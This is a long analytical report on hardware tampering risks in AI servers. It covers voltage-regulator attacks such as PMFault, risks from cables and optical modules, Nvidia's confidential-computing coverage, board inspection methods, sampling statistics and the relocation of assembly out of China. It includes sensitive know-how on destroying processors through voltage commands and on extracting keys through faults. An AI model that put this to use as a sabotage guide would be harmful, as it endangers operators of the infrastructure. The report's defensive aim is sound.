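Many power modules with digital controllers use PMBus, a standard for sending commands over two wires. The manufacturer Flex Power Modules says customers can configure, control and monitor its digital products this way. *VolTune* (2026) adjusts the voltage of programmable chips with commands that include setting the module's output and the level at which it reports a fault. According to the System Management Interface Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions*, manufacturers may create their own commands, such as one for loading firmware, and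 they certify their own compliance with the standard.

A module doesn't need these commands to start. According to Electronic Design's *The Basics Of PMBus Design*, it gets its default settings from permanent memory or from how its pins are connected. George Lakkas, writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, describes a "set-and-forget" mode in which someone programs the module once and then it runs without using the bus. Whoever writes the settings last therefore decides how the module behaves, and the BMC has no bus traffic to inspect.

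A dishonest factory could loosen the module's protective limits without changing its normal voltage. Tests of normal operation would not detect the change, which would matter only when some other fault occurred. A careful builder could read the settings back and compare them with the approved ones. Altered firmware could defeat that check by returning false values, but writing it takes far more skill than changing a setting and may require the chip designer's tools.

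### PMFault

*PMFault*, by Chen and Oswald (2023) of the University of Birmingham, is the clearest demonstration of what a voltage regulator can do to a server. They worked mainly on the X11SSL-CF, a widely used Supermicro board, with an Intel Xeon processor and a regulator from Monolithic Power Systems. By default, the board connected the BMC to the regulator's command wires. The BMC did not properly verify its firmware, so an attacker with full control of the server's operating system could take over the BMC and use it to change the processor's voltage.

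Lowering the voltage made the processor miscalculate. The researchers used this against SGX, an Intel feature meant to protect a program's secrets even from the server's administrator. In 253 automated trials, they caused an error 194 times. They could use 66 of those errors to work out a private signing key, a rate of about one key every eight minutes.

Intel's specified maximum for the processor was 1.52 volts, but the regulator could briefly supply 2.84. Two pulses at the higher voltage destroyed the processor within seconds. Chen and Oswald repeated the experiment on an identical processor, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

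Two other Supermicro boards of the same generation crashed when the researchers lowered their voltage remotely. On an ASRock board with a different make of regulator, they only managed to turn the processor off, but someone then had to disconnect the power by hand to revive the server.

Supermicro acknowledged the problem and said it was looking into fixes for the affected generation. Its next generation already had signed BMC firmware and a filter that blocked direct commands to the regulator. Chen and Oswald could not make the attack work on the one such board they tested. Intel said its own server boards were not vulnerable and did not comment on the consequences for SGX.

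PMFault shows what a voltage regulator can do to a processor, although nobody tampered with a part in that attack. A factory that controlled the regulator's firmware would have the same power over the processor without breaking into the BMC, so signed BMC firmware would not stop it. Chen and Oswald recommend regulators with a fixed voltage limit, which would block a dangerous command from elsewhere in the server, but a dishonest module maker could leave the limit out.

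### Work since PMFault

The System Management Interface Forum, the industry group behind PMBus, responded within weeks. Its *PMBus® Specification Working Group Addressing Security Concerns* (2023) explained that the standard had relied since 2005 on the security of the devices that control the bus. Version 1.5, due later that year, would let designers authenticate modules and restrict who could change their settings. In September 2025, the forum's *Current Specifications* still listed version 1.4 as the latest. By July 2026, its *PMBus® Application Profiles & Application Notes* included a 112-page profile for secure devices.

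Authentication would make it harder to replace a genuine module with a fake or to send a module unauthorised commands. It would offer little protection if the genuine maker is the attacker, because that maker's modules would pass the authentication check.

Remote attackers may not need a tampered module to cause physical damage. In March 2025, the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's BMC firmware that let an attacker bypass the login. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could use the flaw to cause physical damage by changing voltage settings. Nvidia is among the many companies whose devices use AMI's BMC products, though Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw only in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, this was the first BMC flaw added to the American cyber agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.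 NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* dates that listing to 25 June 2025. None of these accounts describes anyone using the flaw to destroy a processor.

Designers are moving toward faster and more precise voltage regulators because these save energy, but they may also make voltage attacks easier. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of such attacks, notes that an attacker has less control if a regulator changes voltage slowly or in large steps.

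GPUs have the same kind of weakness. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes experiments in which software on the main processor set a GPU's voltage and frequency outside their specifications, causing random errors. The survey adds that well-trained neural networks tolerate errors better than encryption does. Subtly corrupting a model's answers would therefore be harder for a saboteur than crashing the machine.

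A power module is poorly suited to spying, but its maker could attempt a side-channel attack, because the current a processor draws varies with its work. *Information Leakage through Physical Layer Supply Voltage Coupling Vulnerability* (2024) reports a test on small hobby boards in which measurements at a voltage regulator's output revealed a round of encryption on a separate microcontroller that shared the power source. A server's regulator is closer to its processor than the tested regulator was to the microcontroller, but the currents in a server are much larger and noisier.

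The module would then have to get the data out. At PMBus's top speed of about a million clock cycles a second, with nine cycles for each byte, it could send at most 111,000 bytes a second. Sending a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than 100 days, and the parameters don't pass through the power module anyway. A spy would have to go after encryption keys, which are only a few dozen bytes long, and would need something else, such as altered BMC firmware, to collect them.

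### Active cables and identification chips

Active cables, unlike plain copper ones, have chips in their plugs that clean up or amplify the signal. Optical modules convert the signal to light for longer distances. The more complex cables and modules have a signal processor, a microcontroller and firmware that the owner can update. Optical modules mainly connect racks to one another, and Chinese companies such as Innolight and Eoptolink are among their largest makers.

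An optical module handles every bit on its link, which could include model weights on their way from storage to the GPUs. Copying the weights would be difficult, because traffic at 800 gigabits a second would fill a megabyte of spare memory in the module in ten microseconds. The module would therefore have to pick out small, valuable pieces of data and send them through the customer's own network. If the computers at each end encrypt the traffic, the module would get nothing readable. Sabotage is easier, because the module only has to drop the link or add errors.

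Many cables and plug-in parts also have an identification chip, usually a small memory that holds the maker's name, the serial number and the cable's length. The chip normally runs no code. False data could make the server reject the cable or use the wrong signal settings. Carefully malformed data might also exploit a bug in the software that reads it, but an attacker would need to know of the bug in advance.

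Identification and management wires can matter more than the chip. Chen and Oswald found that a plug-in card on their main test board could use its connector to reach the regulator's command wires if the owner changed one setting. A card with altered firmware could then carry out the same voltage attacks. The manufacturer left this connection off by default, but Chen and Oswald warned that an owner might turn it on without realising the risk.

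### Ranking the parts

The tables rank these parts from most to least practical for tampering, assuming a server without secure boot or encrypted links. The ratings are judgements. "Disguised chip" means one fitted during board mounting, and "passive part" means a genuine one from its usual maker.

For spying:

| Part | Access and time | Position | Ability to act | Survival through testing | Delivery to a chosen victim | Collection |
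|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised chip | Good | Good on a management line | Fair; very little space | Fair | Fair; good for custom boards | Fair, through the BMC |
| Optical module or active cable | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair; better if the buyer orders its own version | Poor |
| Power module | Good | Poor; current only | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor without an accomplice |
| Identification chip | Good | Fair | Poor; needs a software flaw | Good | Fair | Poor |
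| Passive part | Good | Left to chance | None | Good | Very poor | None |

For sabotage:

| Part | Access and time | Position | Ability to act | Survival through testing | Delivery to a chosen victim | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power module | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Good with altered firmware; poor with settings alone |
| Disguised chip | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Fair; good for custom boards | Good |
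| Optical module or active cable | Good | Fair; one link each | Good | Good | Fair; better if the buyer orders its own version | Good with altered firmware |
| Identification chip | Good | Fair | Fair; can disable a link | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Passive part | Good | Left to chance | Fair | Good | Very poor | Very poor |

Power modules rank first for sabotage because they can destroy an expensive processor and, unlike a badly made board or capacitor, may let the attacker choose when they fail. For example, a controller with altered firmware could count its hours of operation, so modules switched on together would fail at about the same time.

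The rating of fair for delivery may also understate the danger. A spy has to reach a particular company, but a government preparing for a conflict might be content to disable every server of one model, if its own country used few of them. A module maker could do that knowing only the server model. But a single engineer who compared a module's settings or firmware with the approved version could expose the operation.

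## What secure design and inspection can catch

The ratings for each tier so far are for a server without secure boot or encrypted links. Many servers have at least some of these protections, and a buyer can also inspect boards for unauthorised changes. Each defence has different gaps. Encryption can stop an implant from reading data, but it doesn't prevent a thinned wire from breaking. An X-ray might reveal the thinned wire, but only on boards that someone scans.

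### The argument for secure design

Harrison and colleagues argue that designers should rely first on security architecture, and then inspect boards for whatever it leaves exposed. They use "security architecture" to mean the way a system's chips identify each other and protect the data passing between them.

When two processors on a board start up, each proves its identity with a secret key, and the two agree on a new key for encrypting their traffic and detecting changes to it. A memory chip can't prove its identity, so the processor checks the chip's contents instead. It verifies the signature on firmware before running it and can encrypt working data before sending it to memory. If a processor has to accept a device it can't identify, it can limit which parts of memory the device can reach. When designers do all this correctly, someone who tampers with the board can't read protected data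 or change it unnoticed.

The argument depends mainly on the chips being trustworthy. Harrison and colleagues consider that reasonable for most buyers because chips are much harder to alter than boards, though they accept that a government might do it anyway. A chip's features are a hundred to a million times smaller than a board's, and an attacker may have to make sense of more than a billion transistors, compared with thousands of parts at most on a board. A buyer who fears government tampering needs separate defences for the chips, but secure design would still block the easier attacks on the board.

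If the attacker is Chinese, the assumption is fairly safe for Nvidia's GPUs, because TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. It is weaker for the small controllers in power modules, optical modules and cables, because the controllers' origins are harder to trace.

Someone also has to put the right keys and settings into the chips. A dishonest factory could install its own key, and the chip would then accept the factory's firmware as genuine. Harrison and colleagues point to a commercial system that avoids this, so that even an untrusted factory can do the installation. The chip first proves its identity, then receives its firmware, its security settings, and its secrets in a form that only the chip can read.

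Cryptography doesn't help with parts that can't use it, such as voltage regulators, reset lines and fan-control circuits. It also can't stop someone from destroying a board. Harrison and colleagues recommend physical inspection and electrical measurement for these cases.

### What fifty attacks had in common

Harrison and colleagues surveyed more than fifty attacks, some of them only proposals, and asked which missing protection made each one possible. The table gives an example of each type of failure, with a rough equivalent in an AI server.

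| What the designers failed to do | Example in the survey | Equivalent in an AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Check stored code or data | Researchers replaced a voting machine's firmware with a chess program | A BMC that runs unsigned firmware |
| Encrypt secrets outside the chip | Cheap equipment read disk-encryption keys on the wires between a security chip and the processor | Unencrypted links between GPUs |
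| Authenticate a component | A malicious phone screen recorded touches and sent false ones | A substituted network card |
| Check data arriving at the chip | A device behind a fingerprint sensor replayed old fingerprints | Altered traffic between processor and GPU |
| Restrict untrusted devices | A microcontroller on an open service port changed a firewall's settings | An open service port on the BMC |
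| Nothing; secure design can't help | A USB device destroyed computers with high voltage | A power module that destroys a processor |

Most of the attacks relied on one of the first five failures. Few of the systems were designed to resist tampering with the board. According to Harrison and colleagues, the only such designs that failed were the first two generations of Microsoft's Xbox games console and some small microcontrollers that attackers disrupted through their power supply.

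This is good evidence that implants have mostly succeeded against weak designs, but weaker evidence of how a well-designed server would fare against a government. The survey covers attacks that researchers and hobbyists published, plus a leaked American catalogue, and hobbyists pick easy targets. Secure design also does not stop some attacks. These include physical sabotage, the attack a board fabricator or power-module maker is best placed to carry out, and some kinds of spying, such as implants that broadcast sound from the room or reveal a machine's location.

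### The Xbox, from 2001 to 2013

Microsoft wanted to stop people from running pirated games on consoles they owned. The attackers were amateurs, but they could solder to the board and work on it for as long as they liked, which is better access than most spies would have to a server.

The original Xbox of 2001 kept its first start-up code in a chip beside the main processor. At every start, that chip sent the code and the key for decrypting the next stage across the board unencrypted. Microsoft had assumed that the signals were too fast for amateurs to read. Hackers read them, and then found that a programming mistake had disabled the check on the next stage. This let them add a small chip, known as a modchip, that supplied altered software.

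Microsoft changed the key but sent the new one over the same wires. It also replaced the broken check with one that computed a short fingerprint of the code. Flipping certain pairs of bits left the fingerprint unchanged, so hackers flipped a pair that redirected the processor to their own program.

The Xbox 360 of 2005 had a much better design, and its remaining faults were mostly in the details. For example, the console compared a secret check value one byte at a time and stopped at the first wrong byte, so an attacker could time each failure to learn how many bytes were right. For a 16-byte value, this cuts the maximum number of guesses from 256^16 to 16 × 256, or 4,096. A microcontroller attached to the board could try them all within a day.

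Other hackers sent the Xbox 360's processor a reset pulse too short to restart it. If the pulse arrived while the processor was checking its software, the processor accepted altered software as genuine. Microsoft removed the signals that the hackers used to time the pulse, but they found substitutes. The last version of the console stopped the attack with random delays, repeated checks and a better filter on the reset line inside the processor.

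The disc drive was another weak point, because its controller ran firmware without checking it and some models stored a secret key unencrypted. In one later version, Microsoft hardwired a write-protection pin inside the chip's package, and hackers drilled into the package to cut the wire.

Microsoft designed the 2013 Xbox One so that a single chip treats everything outside it as untrusted. A separate security processor within that chip holds the keys, and the main processor can't read them. The disc drive's controller, the only other chip that matters for security, checks its own firmware. As of 2025, Harrison and colleagues knew of no tampering attack on the Xbox One or on the final Xbox 360.

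The Xbox One's design is relevant to servers because AMD later offered a similar form of memory encryption in its server processors. But Microsoft took twelve years and three console generations to arrive at that design, while thousands of hobbyists found and published its mistakes. Nvidia changes its racks every year or two, and few outsiders have one to experiment on. Similar mistakes could go unnoticed much longer, except by a government that can afford to buy a rack and take it apart.

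### Protection between the processor and the GPU

Nvidia's equivalent is a group of features it calls confidential computing, meant to keep a customer's data secret even from the company that runs the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how it works on Nvidia's two previous generations of GPU.

Each GPU has a secret key built into its silicon and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. When the server starts in a confidential mode, the GPU and its driver on the main processor agree on a shared key. The GPU must then pass attestation, in which it proves its identity and reports its firmware, before programs can run on it.

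According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a customer can withhold the decryption key for an AI model's weights until the processor and the GPU have both passed attestation. The weights can then travel encrypted from storage to the server, so a tampered board along the way would carry only unreadable data.

The encryption between processor and GPU also hides repeated messages and detects altered or replayed ones. Both ends keep a counter and mix its value into the encryption of each message, so identical messages produce different scrambled data and an eavesdropper cannot recognise repeats. The sender also attaches a tag calculated from the message and the key, which no longer matches if an implant changes the message. If the implant records a valid message and sends it again later, decryption fails because the receiver's counter has moved on.

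Nertney and Mandakolathur say these modes address "basic physical attacks," including devices inserted on the connections to the GPU and to memory, but not "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service. They don't say exactly where the line between basic and sophisticated falls, so tampering at a board factory could plausibly count as either.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch the connection between a server processor and its memory. Server processors encrypt this memory without a counter, so the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. The researchers used these repeats to recover the keys that Intel servers use for attestation. They could then pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one and use Nvidia's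 GPU attestation to support the deception. They controlled the server's software, and their equipment was far too large to hide on a board, but the attack shows that encrypted memory can still leak secrets to someone with access to the wires.

### Links between GPUs

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections. When a model is answering questions, each GPU usually keeps a share of the weights, and the links carry mostly intermediate results. In many training systems, though, GPUs repeatedly send each other pieces of the weights. Traffic between a GPU and its high-bandwidth memory stays inside the chip package, so it never reaches the board.

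On the Hopper generation, NVLink traffic is unencrypted even in the confidential mode for eight GPUs. *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, includes a reply confirming that a physical attack could expose this traffic and calling the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". According to the reply, the attack would be hard because equipment that can decode Nvidia's proprietary NVLink is scarce, and because the attacker would probably have to change the board's wiring, which might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. A dishonest board fabricator could make that change, since it produces the wiring in the first place. The disturbance is a more serious obstacle, because links this fast have little margin for the disturbance a tap would cause.

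Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software came later. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted links among up to eight GPUs, while NVIDIA's *580TRD1 Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* from the same month listed the B200, a Blackwell model, only for single-GPU protection. A user in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, later reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, a way of packaging protected software, have since added the B300 with multiple GPUs.

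The protection in GB200 and GB300 racks is much less clear. These racks pair Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own Grace processors, while Nertney and Mandakolathur list only Intel and AMD processors as suitable for the confidential modes. A reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* explains that Nvidia fixed the design of Grace before Arm, which designs Grace's cores, had fully ratified a standard for confidential computing. But a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* describes the missing support as specific to the small GB10 chip, which implies that the big racks have it. Supermicro's *Secure AI* also advertises confidential computing with GB300 racks. Until Nvidia says in writing which links these racks encrypt, a buyer would be wise to assume that the links between GPUs are unencrypted.

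Nvidia makes a much stronger claim for Vera Rubin. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the protection extends to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes it as the first such rack, "with every bus encrypted in transit". "Every bus" presumably means the fast links that carry customers' data. Neither description covers the slow wires to voltage regulators or the BMC's firmware memory, which are the wires an implant could most easily use.

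### Network cards and the management controller

Data also leaves the server through network cards. Nvidia's networking documentation describes a public service that supplies certificates for attesting its network devices, which lets a server detect a substituted card. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that Nvidia's DOCA software can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second. If the operator enabled it, this encryption would keep a spying optical module from reading the data.

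Nertney and Mandakolathur say that in the confidential modes, the GPU blocks the BMC from reaching a customer's data and gives it only basic information about the card's health. The modes also disable the GPU's debugging port. A hijacked BMC should therefore not be able to read model weights from a GPU, though it could still turn the server off.

Harrison and colleagues, citing Trammell Hudson's 2018 work, say that typical BMCs load firmware from their own memory without checking it. The newer Aspeed AST2600, used in the Rubin reference design, can verify a signature before it runs anything, but the server maker has to enable this and permanently set the key. There is little public evidence of which AI servers are set up this way. A buyer can ask the maker for the key's fingerprint and load a wrongly signed test image into a sample server to confirm that the BMC refuses to start.

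| Path | Hopper, eight GPUs | Blackwell, eight GPUs | GB200 and GB300 racks | Vera Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted in confidential mode | Encrypted in confidential mode | Unclear | Encrypted, according to Nvidia |
| GPU to GPU | Not encrypted | Encrypted in confidential mode, with recent software | Unclear | Encrypted, according to Nvidia |
| Network | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional, at up to 800 gigabits a second |
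| BMC to its firmware memory | Depends on the server maker | Depends on the server maker | Depends on the server maker | Chip can check signatures; use unconfirmed |
| Commands to voltage regulators | No protection from the GPU's encryption | Same | Same | Same |

### Protections that customers have to turn on

The confidential modes on Hopper and Blackwell are optional and run programs inside an isolated virtual machine. A company that runs its training software directly on the servers would have to move it into such a virtual machine to use them. Tech Edition lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Microsoft Azure and SpaceXAI among the cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, but most of their customers may not use it.

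One reason to leave this protection off is that it slows the system. NVIDIA compared an eight-GPU-class B300 system with and without protection while it ran Qwen 3.5, a large Chinese language model. Protection reduced output per GPU by about 4% on average, with a range of 1.0% to 7.5% across fourteen workload combinations. For a company with 10,000 GPUs, the average loss equals the output of about 400 GPUs. NVIDIA tested the model answering questions, not training, in which GPUs usually exchange more data.

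When the protections are off, model weights cross the board in readable form at several points, including the connection from the processor to each GPU. To steal them, an implant would still have to tap a very fast link and get the data out of the building.

Operators can make the second part harder without knowing anything about the board. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special facilities for running AI models that even the most capable governments want to steal. These would divide the system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. They would also have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, not for ordinary commercial use.

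### Cameras and X-rays

Inspectors can photograph a board, X-ray it or measure it electrically. Photography is the quickest and cheapest method. Photographs show extra parts, wrong markings and changes to the surface wiring, but not anything inside the board or under another component. On a Rubin processor board, an inspector has to take them before the factory attaches the cold plate, or else remove the plate.

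An ordinary X-ray image shows all of a circuit board's copper layers on top of one another. Computed tomography (CT) combines many X-ray images taken from different angles to show each layer separately, which can reveal a buried chip or an extra wire.

Researchers disagree about how practical X-ray inspection is. *Toward High-Confidence System-Level Tamper Detection using Impedance Sensing* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a 2018 IEEE Spectrum article about a University of Florida system that combines photographs, CT and AI. Mark Tehranipoor, Harrison's co-author, directed the work and said the system could have found the alleged Supermicro chip in "seconds to minutes". He estimated that those boards had about a dozen layers, and said companies weren't using such systems because nobody had shown the attack to be real. The developers of a competing electrical method object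 that X-ray inspection is expensive and requires removing components.

AI server boards are much harder to scan than the boards in that article. A CT scanner with a detector 4,000 pixels wide can show a 400-millimetre board in steps of about 0.1 millimetres, twice the width of the finest wires. To see details of 0.01 millimetres, it has to scan areas about 40 millimetres across, so a 400 by 300 millimetre board would need 80 scans. The dozens of copper layers would also absorb and scatter much of the X-ray beam. Scanning a few suspicious areas, such as the area around the BMC, is far more realistic than scanning every board in full.

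Cutting a board open may work better for detecting sabotage. Fabricators commonly make small test strips on the same panel as each board, and a laboratory can slice one up and measure the copper plating under a microscope. A dishonest fabricator could supply good strips with bad boards, so a careful buyer would also cut open an occasional finished board.

### Electrical fingerprints

Nearly every active part on a board connects to the board's power network, the copper and capacitors that distribute electricity. An added chip slightly changes the network's impedance, or how strongly it opposes alternating current at each frequency. An inspector can measure the impedance with probes while the board is switched off and compare the curve with a clean board's.

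Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on seven types of board in *PDNPulse*. They measured at several points, from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz, and calculated how far apart any two boards' curves were. The method flags a board that differs from the clean ones by more than they normally differ from each other.

| Board | Sample | Change to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom processor board | 4 boards, with additions switched on and off | Added microcontroller or resistor | All detected |
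| Arduino Due | 5 clean, 5 altered | Three added circuits | All detected, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z1 | 3 original, 2 altered | Main chip replaced with a recycled one | All detected, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z2 | 3 original, 2 altered | Main chip replaced with a recycled one | Errors with a single threshold |
| MSI computer motherboard | 4 from one production line, 3 from another | One different transistor | All detected, no false alarms |
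| Intel network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Cheaper parts | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Uno | 13 official, 26 from other makers | Different makers' parts | All detected, no false alarms |

On six of the seven types, the method detected every altered board without a false alarm. The samples are too small to justify much confidence in that result. A method that caught only 55% of altered boards would still have a 5% chance of catching five out of five. Also, in several tests the "altered" boards were genuine products from another maker or production line.

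Two of the clean PYNQ-Z2 boards had main chips made in the same week of 2020, and the third had a chip made twelve weeks earlier. The third board differed more from the other two than one of them did from a tampered board, so an inspector could confuse normal variation with tampering. Zhu and colleagues say an inspector can avoid this by recording clean samples from every batch. That is easier with hobby boards than with a server whose thousands of parts come from changing suppliers.

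Capacitors also help to hide an implant. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues placed a small microcontroller beside some capacitors and measured from a single point elsewhere on the board. Detection accuracy was at most 52.3%, barely better than chance. Measuring between two points on either side of the microcontroller worked better, but accuracy fell again when they doubled the number of capacitors. The most complex boards they tested had six layers and hundreds of parts, so the method might do considerably worse on a more complex AI server board.

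The method can also miss anything that doesn't use the power network. An implant that draws its power from a data line, like the disguised resistor Hudson proposed, may leave little trace. Passive changes to signal wiring are outside the method's scope. The method also can't distinguish tampering from a manufacturing fault. One of the altered Arduino boards looked very different from the other four, and Zhu and colleagues couldn't explain why.

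Mosavirik and colleagues describe a version in which a chip measures the board's power network while the server is running. The chip compares its readings with ones recorded earlier in a trusted place, so it could raise an alarm if someone alters the board in transit or in the data centre. It would not detect a change made before the first readings.

### The trouble with golden references

Most of these methods need a golden reference, such as a board or image that the inspector knows to be clean. If the reference comes from the factory under suspicion, a match shows only that the factory made both boards the same way, so a factory that put the same hidden chip in every board would pass the inspection.

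A buyer could have a second, unrelated factory make a few boards from the same design for comparison. An attacker would then have to corrupt both factories in the same way to avoid detection. But honest factories use different laminates, plating and parts, and with the MSI motherboards, a single transistor from another supplier was enough to trigger the alarm. The inspector would have to explain many harmless differences.

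Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024), in *Parasitic Circus*, tried to detect tampering without a clean board for comparison. They simulated a board's electrical behaviour from its design files and compared the simulation with measurements, using a score that was low when the two matched closely. Their test board had room for 242 components, and they imitated tampering by adding up to nine capacitors in stages.

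The altered board usually stood out. A board with two capacitors scored 24 against its own simulation and more than 1,200 against the simulations with five, seven or nine. But the margins were sometimes very small. Against the simulation with three capacitors, the correct board scored 30 and a board missing one of them scored 33, partly because that capacitor belonged to a neighbouring power network. The board with seven capacitors scored 170 against its own simulation but only 60 against the one with five, so it matched the wrong design better than its own.

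Safa and colleagues tested a single design and gave no detection rate. Their method also requires knowing each part's small electrical imperfections, which even its maker may not know exactly. They imitated counterfeit parts by changing numbers in the simulation and did not install any real counterfeits. The method is promising for a simple board, but nobody has shown that it would work on one with thousands of parts.

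Comparing CT images with the design files also avoids the need for a clean board, provided the inspector gets the files from the designer rather than the factory. Nvidia could do this for its processor boards. A cloud company that buys those boards normally can't, because Nvidia keeps the full design to itself, but the company could check a management module it designed. It would first have to account for the fabricator's legitimate edits.

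Harrison and colleagues write that hardly anyone has measured how subtle a realistic attack can be, or how much clean boards vary with temperature and manufacturing. Until someone does, a claim of 100% detection applies only to the changes tested, and an attacker could make different ones.

### What a sample can show

Thoroughly inspecting every board would take too long, so a buyer has to inspect a sample. Suppose 1% of the boards in a large shipment are altered and inspection always detects an altered board. If the buyer inspects 100 boards at random, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the buyer has about a 63% chance of catching at least one altered board.

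| Share of boards altered | Chance of catching at least one in 100 | Boards needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

These chances are lower if inspection misses some altered boards. If it finds only half of the altered boards it examines, the 63% falls to 39%. Inspection can also raise false alarms, which take days to investigate. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean boards, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 100 clean boards.

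Even if perfect inspection of 100 boards finds nothing, the buyer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 3% of the shipment is altered. Within that limit, more than 500 of the 18,000 management modules in an order of 1,000 Rubin racks could still be altered.

Sampling is weakest against a factory that alters only a few boards for a chosen victim. If ten of those 18,000 modules had an implant, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the buyer would have to inspect about 4,700 modules, more than a quarter of the order. Signed firmware costs far less at that scale, because every BMC checks its own firmware each time it starts.

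The buyer also has to choose which boards to inspect, at random and after delivery. A factory that chooses the samples can send clean ones, and boards that pass inspection at the factory could be swapped before they arrive.

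## Whether moving final assembly reduces the exposure

Secure design and inspection both leave gaps, so a buyer may also want to keep attackers away from the hardware in the first place. Moving final assembly out of China is the most visible way to do that. As a security measure, it depends on four premises:

1. Final assembly gives an attacker better access than any earlier stage.
2. Moving final assembly takes that access away.
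3. The tiers that stay in China give an attacker less.
4. An attacker who loses access to final assembly can't simply work through those tiers instead.

Companies also have other reasons to move, such as tariffs and faster delivery, but only the security case depends on these premises. Its strength also depends partly on what work the new plants do.

### What has moved

Eight Taiwanese manufacturers have disclosed about $2.9 billion of factory deals and investment plans in Texas since January 2024 (Wang, 2026, *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion*). That is nearly half of their commitments to factory sites across the United States. For comparison, the Chinese board maker Victory Giant spent about $530 million in the first quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would spend $2.9 billion in under a year and a half.

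Wistron opened a factory in Fort Worth in July 2026. *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (Lee, 2026) describes it as the first American mass-production plant among Nvidia's contract manufacturers. The plant's main product is an assembled board, although Wistron's announcement of capacity to "assemble and test" AI systems could suggest final assembly. According to NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth*, one production cell makes the GB300 Superchip, a processor board that combines GPUs with a CPU, and a second cell will make the Vera Rubin version. Nvidia expects the plant to reach tens of thousands of boards a month this year. A Rubin rack needs 36 processor boards, so 20,000 boards a month would be enough for about 555 racks a month.

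Neither company says whether Wistron loads firmware in Fort Worth. NVIDIA's *Wistron Accelerates and Scales Advanced Manufacturing of AI Infrastructure* describes automated cameras on mounting lines and stress tests of working systems at Wistron's plants in general, not specifically at Fort Worth. A processor board can't run a stress test without firmware, so if Wistron runs these tests in Fort Worth, it either loads the firmware itself or receives memory chips that another company has programmed.

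Foxconn works for two customers in Houston. One is Apple, which began making AI servers there in 2025 for its own data centres, "including logic boards produced onsite" (Apple, 2026). Apple doesn't name the manufacturer, but The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026) identifies the tenant as Q-Edge, a Foxconn subsidiary, and says an expansion should be complete in early 2027. "Produced" almost certainly means that workers mount parts on bare boards made elsewhere, because making the bare boards would require a large chemical plating operation, and neither Apple nor The Real Deal mentions one.

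The other customer is Nvidia. In August 2026, Nvidia said that Foxconn was still building a Houston factory for its systems, including modules for GB300 trays. Foxconn will also fill shipping containers with Vera Rubin equipment in Houston and test them before delivery, which is expected to start in early 2027, according to Yicai's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元，预计2027年初交付* (2026). A customer with a prepared site could have a container running within 14 days of its arrival. That leaves little time to inspect the racks, so the Houston plant may be the last place where anyone looks closely at the hardware.

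Foxconn planned its factory in Guadalajara, Mexico, to make Nvidia's Blackwell HGX systems, which are built around a board with eight GPUs. In *Foxconn Trains Robots, Streamlines Assembly With NVIDIA AI and Omniverse*, Huang describes engineers designing the assembly line and training its robots in a simulation before production began. In *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico*, Tu (2026) reports that the company was still expanding in the US and Mexico in August.

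| Plant | Mounts parts on boards | Loads firmware | Builds servers, trays or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wistron, Fort Worth | Yes, processor boards | Probably; unannounced | Unclear; "assemble and test" could mean boards only |
| Foxconn for Apple, Houston | Yes, according to Apple | Probably; unannounced | Yes, complete servers |
| Foxconn for Nvidia, Houston | Unclear | Probably, before testing | Planned, including whole containers |
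| Foxconn, Guadalajara | Unclear | Unclear | Planned for eight-GPU systems |

Board mounting, as well as later work, has moved to at least two of these plants, which is more than the relocation argument requires. This matters particularly for Apple because its servers are custom products, so anyone who mounts parts on an Apple server board knows who will use it.

### How good the access is at final assembly

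Final assembly is a nearly ideal stage at which to alter firmware, because the builder can handle the firmware for a whole rack and knows who the buyer is.

Adding a chip is harder during final assembly, because the boards arrive with their parts already in place and, in Rubin's case, under a cold plate. Nvidia says a Rubin tray takes five minutes to assemble, so a worker who spent half an hour on one would also stand out. An attacker would have a better chance when the parts are being mounted on the boards, because one extra part among thousands is much less conspicuous.

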